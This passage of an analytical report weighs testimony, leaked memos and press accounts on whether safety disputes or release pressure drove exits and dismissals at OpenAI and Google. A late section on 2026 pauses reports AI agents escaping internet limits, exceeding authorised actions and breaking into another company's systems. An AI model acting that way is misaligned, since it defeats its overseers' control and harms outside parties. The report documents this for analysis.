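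In the podcast she also described a quarrel that escalated the conflict. In October 2023 she had co-published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. She said Altman was furious and began lying to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever testified that he thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and that at one point he had told Altman he supported removing her. In November he voted with her to remove Altman. The paper was about safety, but they were fighting over whether a director should publicly praise a competitor, and over what Altman had told other directors about her.

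According to KEYT, Altman denied the main charge, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board", and attributed some of the conflict to "misunderstandings". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he replied "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever gave the most detailed account. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains part of it, in question-and-answer form, from his questioning on 1 October 2025. Before the firing, he had written a 52-page memo about Altman. The independent directors (D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley) had asked him for evidence, and he thought the request probably came from D'Angelo. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only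 to those three directors, in a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He thought that if Altman found out about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever believed the board should fire Altman.

The headings that lawyers read out during the deposition are mostly about management. One was "Pitting People Against Each Other". In another, Altman was accused of retaliating subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback. Sutskever also complained that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run. One heading referred to the deployment safety board, but the accusation was that Altman had lied to Murati about a colleague's opinion.

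Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year" but had not made plans, because it wasn't feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession for different reasons. Their departures help explain why the board acted in November 2023 and not earlier. If Sutskever's memory is right, his doubts began by about November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the race that followed the release can't have started them.

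OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, found several weaknesses in the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had also included a claim that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who had described a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he never checked it with Lightcap. He also didn't speak to several other people named in the memo. When asked why not, he said it "didn't occur to me". He told Eddy he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the process before the firing had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

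The testimony also complicates the story of why Dario Amodei left OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. According to the memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He said he didn't know them precisely, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and Altman should have refused. Amodei has attributed his exit to a loss of trust, with safety as a background concern. He may also have lost a struggle over who controlled research. Both explanations could be true, since someone who thinks his colleagues are careless with a dangerous technology has a good reason to want control of it.

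In court on 11 May 2026, Sutskever said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). This is the clearest link he made between the complaint and safety. He was saying that a company run this way would be bad at anything difficult, not that Altman had released something dangerous.

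Sutskever's financial interests make his criticism of Altman more believable. He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and at his deposition he said he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He stood to lose from damaging the company or its chief executive, yet he said under oath that he had thought Altman should be fired. The same interests might have softened his account of his own resignation in May 2024. Although he had distrusted Altman enough to try to remove him, he testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company, which matches his farewell message.

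### Did Murati say it wasn't about safety?

Several articles about Murati's testimony led with safety. Futurism's *Under Oath* said perhaps her most striking claim was that Altman had wrongly told her a new model could skip an internal safety review. But she reportedly also said safety was not her main concern.

In the Business Insider account quoted by Slashdot, Mira Murati denied that her complaint about Altman concerned safety and said "it is about Sam creating chaos." The denial is the reporter's paraphrase, but Peters, writing for another outlet, quotes her describing her criticism as "completely management related" in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026). She had wanted Altman to lead clearly and not to undermine her in an already hard job.

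Her examples fit that description. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, tell people what they wanted to hear, and set executives against each other. According to courtroom notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), she said these problems continued after he came back, when he was slow to make decisions and sometimes avoided controversial ones altogether. Putting off decisions is almost the opposite of rushing products out, although the same chief executive could do both.

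Murati also wanted Altman reinstated. She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him and that the directors had not followed a process people could trust. Her support for his return would be hard to explain if she had believed he was endangering the public, but it makes more sense if she thought he was a difficult boss and that suddenly removing him was worse than keeping him.

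Mira Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, so she might gain from making Altman look bad. But that gives her no obvious reason to play down safety, because an accusation that he was reckless would probably have hurt him more than a complaint about management.

### Three disputed releases

Three releases come up repeatedly in explanations of the firing, and they are the best place to look for a safety disagreement.

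OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. In the Business Insider account, she first learned of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both could be true, and Altman had not told her in either case. She said she wasn't surprised, since she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", but she concluded that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee him.

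Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the whole board had expressed extreme concern that the launch happened "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. When Zilis said she now recalled messages she had earlier said she didn't remember, OpenAI's lawyer remarked that her "long-lost memories" had been recovered. On the launch, though, Toner's testimony supports her.

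Both women objected to not knowing about ChatGPT. Neither is reported as saying that it was unsafe or that she would have voted to stop it. The dispute was about oversight and honesty, but it affects safety indirectly because directors can't ask for more testing of a product they don't know about.

The best-known account of Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India is a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey. She reported that Microsoft had tested the model before its public release without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. A director learned of the test from an employee in a hallway after a long board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

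Lawyers showed Hagey's article to Sutskever during his deposition. He said he hadn't spoken to her and didn't know who had. He confirmed the article's statement that he had been waiting for the board to change before trying to replace Altman. He corrected another statement, saying he had never expected employees to cheer the firing and had thought only that they wouldn't feel strongly about it. Neither statement was about India.

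If the report is accurate, the test comes closer to a safety disagreement than the ChatGPT launch does, because people used the model before its safety review was finished. But Microsoft ran the test, so Microsoft may have been responsible for any rush. The directors again complained that Altman hadn't told them.

Murati's testimony is the main evidence about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review. She said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, and "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. She made sure the model went through the board anyway, to be safe.

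Sutskever described the episode in his memo, and the attorney questioning him at his deposition identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. His account adds little, because he heard about the episode from Murati and never asked Kwon about it. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one, and testified, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

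Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also raised a more serious version in court. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said none was required. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was an expert witness, paid $1,500 an hour to give his opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove, so articles that cite him as evidence of a skipped review are mistaken. Murati testified that she had sent the model for review, which contradicts an important part of the assumption.

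Altman may have lied to Murati or misunderstood something Kwon had told him. Either way, the disagreement was partly about safety, because it concerned whether a model needed a check before release. It was also partly about honesty, which is how both Murati and Sutskever classified it. Neither is quoted as saying that the model was dangerous. Skipping a review would normally save time, so release pressure is a reasonable guess at the motive.

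### The WilmerHale review

Soon after the firing, a special committee of OpenAI's new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to the firing, which "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development or the company's finances.

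This part of the summary directly rejects the idea that the directors removed Altman for moving too fast. The rest is more balanced than OpenAI's use of it in its defence might suggest. According to the summary, the directors acted in good faith and had "broad discretion" to fire Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal" (Fortune, 2024). They expected firing him to ease management problems and didn't foresee the upheaval.

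OpenAI never published the report, as OODAloop (2024) noted, so outsiders can't read the interviews or see how WilmerHale assessed the conflict between Altman's and Kwon's statements. Zilis testified that the failure to publish it concerned her more than anything else about the aftermath, because she thought the public had not heard what really happened. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in the conclusion, since it had just reinstated Altman, and a dispute over dangerous products would have worried customers and investors far more than a boardroom quarrel. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but was too removed from the process to judge the investigation.

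OpenAI's summary is compatible with Murati's story about GPT-4 Turbo. A director who thought Altman had misreported a legal opinion about a safety review could describe the problem as a loss of trust, without having any concern about "product safety" in the narrow sense.

Still, the summary and the testimony agree on the main point, even though they come from people with opposite interests. OpenAI stood to gain from denying that safety was behind the firing, while Musk's lawyers stood to gain from showing that it was, since his case depicted a charity that had betrayed its mission. His lawyers had the directors and Murati under oath, but the testimony they got was mostly about honesty, oversight and chaos.

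### How safety could still have mattered

The directors may have minded dishonesty more because of what OpenAI was building. McCauley said doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Toner said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", meaning that nobody had a clear way to test whether they were safe. Without such a test, directors depend heavily on what the chief executive tells them.

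Events over the weekend also suggest that some directors put the mission ahead of the company. Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea but said the others were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

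OpenAI's lawyer seemed to be hinting at a different motive, that Toner favoured Anthropic for personal reasons. She asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties could equally mean that people who worry about AI safety tend to know one another. Sutskever didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach, and the merger talks came after the firing, so they are weak evidence about why it happened.

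Distrust seems to have been the main cause of Altman's firing, with concern about safety contributing because it made the distrust harder to tolerate. Little in the testimony suggests that the directors would have fired him for releasing the same products on the same dates if he had told them beforehand and reported Kwon's opinion correctly. They might still have fired him, though perhaps with less urgency, if he had been equally misleading about matters unrelated to safety. Release pressure has even less support as a cause. In the reported testimony, nobody who voted to fire Altman blamed a competitor's launch or an investor's demands.

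The agreement between witnesses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because much of what they knew came from Murati, who supplied most of Sutskever's evidence. Toner said the process started when Sutskever approached her. The directors also had experience of their own, including the ChatGPT launch and the dispute over Toner's paper. But if Murati misunderstood Altman on some point, Sutskever's memo would have passed the mistake on to three of the four people who voted.

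### The end of the AGI Readiness team

Musk's lawyers also called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which Miles Brundage had led. The team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and was especially worried about a few companies gaining too much power.

Campbell testified that during her years at OpenAI it became less focused on research and more on commercial products. After the crisis of November 2023 she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In late 2024 the company told her that it was dissolving her team. It offered the members a chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that work. (Piedmont Exedra has her learning at the same time that the Superalignment team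 would close, but OpenAI had already dissolved that team in May.)

Campbell was not a senior leader, so her exit doesn't count as leadership turnover, but her testimony is useful because it describes a reorganisation from the inside. OpenAI closed her team, which gave people who cared about its subject less reason to stay. The company didn't dismiss Campbell, and she didn't resign in protest at a launch. According to an unofficial copy of a trial report, posted by Sarkari Forms, she said that about half of the team left rather than take other jobs at OpenAI. If that is right, OpenAI lost a group of safety staff through a reorganisation, which didn't require anyone to lose an argument about whether a particular model was safe.

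It is less clear that pressure to release products closed the team. Campbell described a general move towards commerce, but the reports of her testimony don't include any reason OpenAI gave for the closure or identify a product that needed the team's staff or computing power. They also don't explain how the closure was connected with Brundage's exit.

According to the same unofficial copy, Campbell told the jury she signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. If other people signed for similar reasons, the letter is poor evidence that the staff thought the directors were wrong about Altman. Although Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, she also said that his company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

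## Documents and reporting on release schedules

The lawyers in Musk v. Altman asked far more about honesty than about testing, so the trial revealed little about how much time OpenAI's safety staff usually get before a launch. Reporters have learned more from employees, outside testers and leaked memos. There is good evidence that OpenAI cut the time for safety testing in 2024 and 2025, but much less evidence that the cuts made any particular leader leave.

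### One week to test GPT-4o

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT and the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing started.

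A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team also said the tests had taken a week. He said this was enough time to finish them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said the company would allow more time in future. The people defending OpenAI confirmed the schedule and disputed only whether it was long enough, which makes it less likely that the anonymous critics exaggerated how short it was.

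The representative's account also makes the week look less reckless than the party invitation does. In April he warned company leaders, including Mira Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o his team had already tested. The team practiced the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI also held back some multimedia features, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted that the company postponed the voice feature until the autumn because safety tests were continuing. Even the unhappy employees had expected the model to pass.

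There is some evidence that competition set the date. The Wall Street Journal reported that September that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, and GPT-4o came out the day before the conference began. (The Journal said the safety staff had nine days, not a week.)

OpenAI announced Ilya Sutskever's resignation the day after the launch, and Jan Leike resigned within days of it. The timing is weak evidence that the rushed tests drove them out. Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's return the previous November. Leike's Superalignment team was separate from the preparedness team, and his public complaint was about priorities and computing power. His quarrel with OpenAI's leaders began before the launch, though the launch may have confirmed what he already thought.

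William Saunders, a research engineer, made the connection more directly. In a podcast interview quoted by Sun Journal, he complained of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, done so that a new product could ship on time. He said he "didn't want to end up working on the Titanic of AI", according to The Decoder. But he was an individual researcher, and he resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out.

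### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate its newest models, including o3. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The newspaper spoke to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). One blamed demand for the model, saying "they want it out faster" and calling this "a recipe for disaster", Windows Central reported. Others said OpenAI was trying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

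The fall from six months to a few days probably overstates the change, because the two figures may not measure the same thing. GPT-4o's week in 2024 covered the preparedness evaluations, while GPT-4's six months seem to cover all testing before its release. OpenAI had also automated many of its tests by 2025, and a company that releases a new model every few months can reuse much of what it learned from the last one. These differences don't show that a few days was enough, but they mean the drop can't tell us how much less careful OpenAI had become.

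The more specific complaints are harder to dismiss. OpenAI had committed to testing whether someone could adapt its models for purposes such as making biological weapons. This involves fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialised data, and it requires custom datasets and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises the Financial Times' findings, reports that OpenAI had done this only with older and less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving a biological task but gave no such results for anything newer. Testers also worked on "checkpoints", versions that OpenAI was still developing, and a former technical employee called this bad practice.

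OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. It said there was no standard requirement for procedures like fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, made a similar complaint under its own name. It wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). METR expected the model to score higher if testers put more work into drawing out its abilities, so a short test is likely to make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is. METR had a reason to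 put this mildly because it needs OpenAI's cooperation to see models early. Daniel Kokotajlo also said on the record that AI companies are "all in a rush" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*), but he had left OpenAI a year earlier and had no first-hand knowledge of how it tested o3.

Anonymous testers know how many days they had, and we should believe them when several agree with each other and with METR. They are less reliable about why OpenAI chose a date, because most probably weren't there when managers decided it. Testers who had plenty of time also had no reason to call a journalist. The biggest problem for this report is that nobody outside the newspaper can find out whether any of the eight later resigned, or how senior they were.

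The preparedness team changed leaders around this time. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken it over in July 2024, announced in April 2025 that he had moved to a new role at OpenAI as an intern. This counts as leadership turnover even though he stayed at the company. He said he moved for a personal reason, to get back to building things after many years as a manager.

### Three exits on one day

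Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph announced on 25 September 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. McGrew was chief research officer and Zoph was a vice-president of research. Murati said she wanted time and space to explore on her own. McGrew said it was time for a break and that he was proud to finish with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed two weeks earlier. Zoph called his exit a personal decision about the next stage of his career. Altman said the three had decided independently, and that the timing of Murati's decision made it sensible to handle the exits together.

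If Altman was right, the three resignations may have come on the same day only because of how OpenAI organised the handover, so the shared date is almost no evidence of a shared cause, such as a protest.

None of the three mentioned safety, but some reporting suggests a conflict over release dates. The Wall Street Journal wrote two days later that Murati had repeatedly delayed planned launches, including search and voice features, because she thought they weren't ready. This is unusually direct evidence of a senior leader at OpenAI resisting the release schedule. But a product can be unready because it works badly rather than because it is unsafe. Murati also seems to have got her way at least some of the time, since the launches slipped. And when GPT-4o was running late, she was among the leaders who agreed to the fallback plan that let OpenAI keep its launch date.

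Constant arguments about launches could still have worn her down, in which case release pressure contributed to her departure. Her later testimony mostly suggests another explanation, because she described Altman as a chaotic manager who undermined her. She had insisted on a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 but stayed for most of another year.

The later moves of the three are a little more informative. Zoph co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Murati, who has since publicly warned that AI governance is lagging behind what the models can do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Her warning doesn't show that she left OpenAI for that reason. Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026, when it was releasing models faster than before. He would have been unlikely to return if he had left because he thought the company was dangerously hasty.

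### The "code red" memo

In December 2025, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had just won wide praise, and Anthropic was gaining business customers. *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2026) summarised a Financial Times article in which ten current and former employees described the effects on staff working on other projects. OpenAI refused or cut funding requests from researchers who weren't working on large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. The teams responsible for Sora, which generates video, and DALL-E, which generates images, had few resources, and OpenAI wound down several other projects.

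Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led the development of o1, left OpenAI in early January 2026 after nearly seven years. He wrote that he wanted to "explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". His explanation is consistent with a dated memo and with ten people's description of the same problem. None of the resignations over safety has this much support from separate kinds of evidence.

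Tworek's dispute was about research freedom, though. He didn't claim that ChatGPT was unsafe or that OpenAI had released it too early. His case supports the idea that competition drives some leaders out of AI companies, but not that safety concerns do. He left only about a month after the memo. He may have decided quickly, but it seems more likely that he was already frustrated and concluded from the memo that things wouldn't improve.

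Mark Chen, who had succeeded McGrew in charge of research, denied that OpenAI was giving up on long-term work. He told the Financial Times that the company was still committed to foundational research, and that putting research into products improved the science by producing faster feedback. His position is reasonable, though it would probably not reassure a researcher whose project had lost its funding. It shows that the two sides disagreed about how to do research.

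The same coverage mentioned two other people whose exits the memo can't have caused. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025, three months before Altman sent it. He had complained of a tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company. Andrea Vallone, who headed safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, went to Anthropic in January 2026, but Wired had reported in November that she would leave at the end of the year. She left a safety job for a company with a reputation for caution, so she may have had a safety disagreement with OpenAI, but it would have begun before the code red.

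### Heidecke and the Chen memo

Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the testing schedule in 2025, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run its safety systems since 2024. Axios listed his exit among several from the safety and alignment teams that summer.

Around the same time, Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. He justified the change by writing that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". As a result, he wrote, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Wired obtained the memo, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quoted these lines.

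No other public document so plainly connects faster releases with a change in safety leadership. Chen was writing to people who knew the schedule and would have noticed if he had described it wrongly. He also had little to gain from telling the safety staff that their work was getting harder. He confirmed at least the general trend that anonymous testers had described to the Financial Times the year before.

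But Chen's wording is weaker evidence of release pressure than it first appears. OpenAI could release models more often and still test each one just as thoroughly. The phrase "in turn" also suggests that releases sped up because training did, and Chen did not mention competitors or revenue in the lines that the press quoted. Above all, he was explaining why the safety teams had a new boss, not why Heidecke was leaving.

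The press accounts of Heidecke's exit quote Chen thanking him for his contributions, but they contain no explanation from Heidecke. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) said the departure was tied to the restructuring rather than to any stated disagreement over safety. He hadn't stated one, but that doesn't show that he left because of the restructuring. Even the order of events is unclear, since The Next Web puts the reorganisation after his exit in one place and before it in another. If he decided to leave before the reorganisation, OpenAI may have used the vacancy to rearrange the teams.

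Heidecke may have left because he objected to putting safety under research, wanted the bigger job that Glaese got, or was tired after five years. OpenAI may also have wanted somebody else. It kept his post, with Saachi Jain as interim head while it looked for a permanent replacement, but added a layer of management above it, which can make a job less attractive to the person who has it. Heidecke's one public comment on speed was that OpenAI had the balance about right. He could have changed his mind over the next fifteen months, but we have no grounds for counting him as a critic.

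Leaked memos, like farewell notes, are less reliable because the writer wants something from the reader. Chen needed safety staff to accept a new boss, and "coordination challenges" was a more tactful reason for the change than, say, dissatisfaction with the previous boss. The leaker also chose which document to release, and journalists chose which lines to print. A memo like this is good evidence of what a company decided and how it justified the decision to its staff, but poor evidence of why somebody else resigned.

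The new structure might still drive safety leaders away in future. Chen said it would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This argument has some merit, because by the time a safety team sees a model only at the end, other people have already made many of the important decisions, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* acknowledged. But a separate team can act as a counterweight to the people trying to make models more capable, and critics cited by The Next Web thought safety staff who report to research would find it harder to delay or block a product. A leader who agreed with those critics might resign over the reporting line even without a dispute about a launch.

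### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, so release pressure does not always determine the schedule. On 7 August it said it was delaying the release of Astra, its most capable model, while it strengthened security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking abilities would reach its highest level of concern, so it moved some testing into more isolated environments. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The first selected customers got Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the delay.

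OpenAI went further the next month, after the model in training got around its internet limits on 20 September. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* adds that the company notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents.

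Withholding a new model was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, which was raising money, preparing for a stock market listing and trying to keep ahead of Anthropic. These decisions suggest that safety can sometimes outweigh the release schedule. But OpenAI made them after its agents had broken into another company's systems and at least one senator had written to demand more information about its security. A serious accident can evidently stop a launch, but it is less clear that a worried head of testing could have done so before anything had gone wrong. The published accounts don't identify who argued for the pauses, or whether any executive argued against them.

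The dates of the pauses also don't match the dates of the departures well. Before the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's incident report dates to 11–13 July, Heidecke had already told staff he was leaving, so neither the attack nor the response to it can explain his decision. David Robinson resigned within about a week of the September pause, when OpenAI had just stopped training its best models and shelved the next one. That timing is hard to explain if safety leaders quit mainly because they lose arguments about particular releases. His essay was about a culture that relied on fixing problems after they appeared, and a pause that follows an accident is an example of that. The pauses may have persuaded other leaders to stay, but people seldom publish their reasons for not resigning.

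## Dismissals whose reasons are disputed

When a company fires someone, it often says the employee broke a rule, while the employee says the real reason was that they raised a concern. Both sides eventually testified under oath about Altman's firing in 2023, but the evidence for the dismissals below is mostly leaked emails, social media posts and short company statements.

### A real ground or a pretext

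An employee can lose her job both because she broke a rule and because she raised a safety objection. This is the case if the company would have overlooked the same breach by someone who had never objected. Proving that she broke the rule or that she objected beforehand therefore doesn't settle why the company fired her.

The best evidence of why a company fired someone is how it treated others who broke the same rule. Suppose 20 employees discuss their work with outsiders on an unapproved messaging app, and 5 of them have criticised the company's safety practices. If the company fires 3 of the 5 critics and none of the other 15, it is enforcing the rule selectively. If it also fires 9 of the other 15, it has fired 60% of each group, and the criticism made no visible difference. Outsiders almost never get these numbers. They would also need to know how the company found the breaches, because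 searching only critics' phones would miss breaches by everyone else.

A dismissal that follows a safety objection is only weak evidence that the objection caused it, because safety staff raise objections as part of their job and almost any dismissal would follow one. The evidence is stronger if the company started investigating the person just after an objection, or suddenly began to punish conduct it had long tolerated. Reasons written down at the time also help, since the company can't easily replace them with better ones later.

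An employee who takes a safety concern to an outside expert may break a confidentiality rule by doing so. It would then be accurate to say both that she leaked and that she raised concerns, and the dispute would be about whether the rule is reasonable.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which discusses the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and biases. Google used such models in its search engine, and Fortune (2020) wrote that the case raised questions about whether the company was hiding ethical concerns about an important technology.

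In November 2020 Google told Gebru to retract the paper. She complained in an email to a group for women at Google's AI laboratory, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She wrote that she had warned the company's public relations and policy staff before starting the paper. Her managers then refused to tell her who had criticised it and offered only to read her the criticisms from a confidential document.

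Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave staff his own account, which Platformer also printed. He said the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. He also said they had ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. But he acknowledged that the paper "was approved for submission", so the authors apparently hadn't just bypassed review.

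Gebru and Google also disagree about whether she resigned. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), she told Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, that she would plan to resign after a transition period unless there was more discussion of the paper. Dean said she had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted about the paper. Google refused the conditions and announced that it accepted her resignation. In a post quoted by Information Age, she replied, "I hadn't resigned," and explained that she had planned to respond after her holiday. The email in which she set her conditions had not been published, according to DatacenterDynamics.

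Kacholia replied to Gebru that her job should end "faster than your email reflects" because her message to the women's group was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager" (Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*). So Google chose the date, for a reason unrelated to Gebru's offer to leave. Calling this a resignation is misleading, but she might well have left within a few months anyway, because Google had refused her conditions.

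Whether Gebru was fired or resigned matters less for the question of cause, because both sides trace her exit to the argument over the paper. A dispute about the ethics of Google's technology was therefore probably the main cause, but not the only one, since much of her email was about how Google treated women and Black employees. To judge whether Google enforced the two-week rule selectively, we would need to know how many other papers it had let through at short notice, which Dean didn't say.

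Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. According to press reports, she had been using software to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* attributes both women's exits to the review of their paper, but in Mitchell's case this leaves out the search and the alleged file transfers. She would have had no reason to run the search without the dispute over the paper, so the dispute may have contributed to her dismissal even if Google would have fired anyone who moved those files.

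### Aschenbrenner's security memo

In April 2024, after an internal investigation, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information (Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner was a researcher on the Superalignment team, not a senior leader. It wasn't clear at the time what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*).

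Aschenbrenner's quarrel with OpenAI was about security. He had written a memo about protecting its models and research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones, and sent it to the board after a major security incident. He says the human resources department gave him an official warning for this, according to the summary of his account in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. Before firing him, OpenAI asked him about his views on safety, the Superalignment team's loyalty, and what he had done when the board fired Altman. He has also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

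If that last claim is accurate, OpenAI was effectively saying that the breach alone deserved a lighter penalty, which is as close as any of these cases comes to an admission of selective enforcement. But the claim comes from Aschenbrenner, and OpenAI had a general reason to look for leakers. The crisis over Altman had led to many leaks, and by mid-January 2024 OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. Those leaks might also explain why investigators asked about the board.

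If Izmailov was fired for a similar leak and had never complained about security, his case would suggest that OpenAI punished leaks regardless of who was responsible. But the reports don't describe what he did or indicate whether he had complained about anything.

### Beiermeister and adult mode

Ryan Beiermeister was the vice-president who led OpenAI's product policy team, which wrote the rules for using its products. She is the only senior leader among the OpenAI employees discussed here. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, and OpenAI planned to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026. Beiermeister told colleagues that she opposed the plan. She also thought the company's safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak and that it wasn't doing enough to keep adult content away from teenagers, according to Landymore's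 *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

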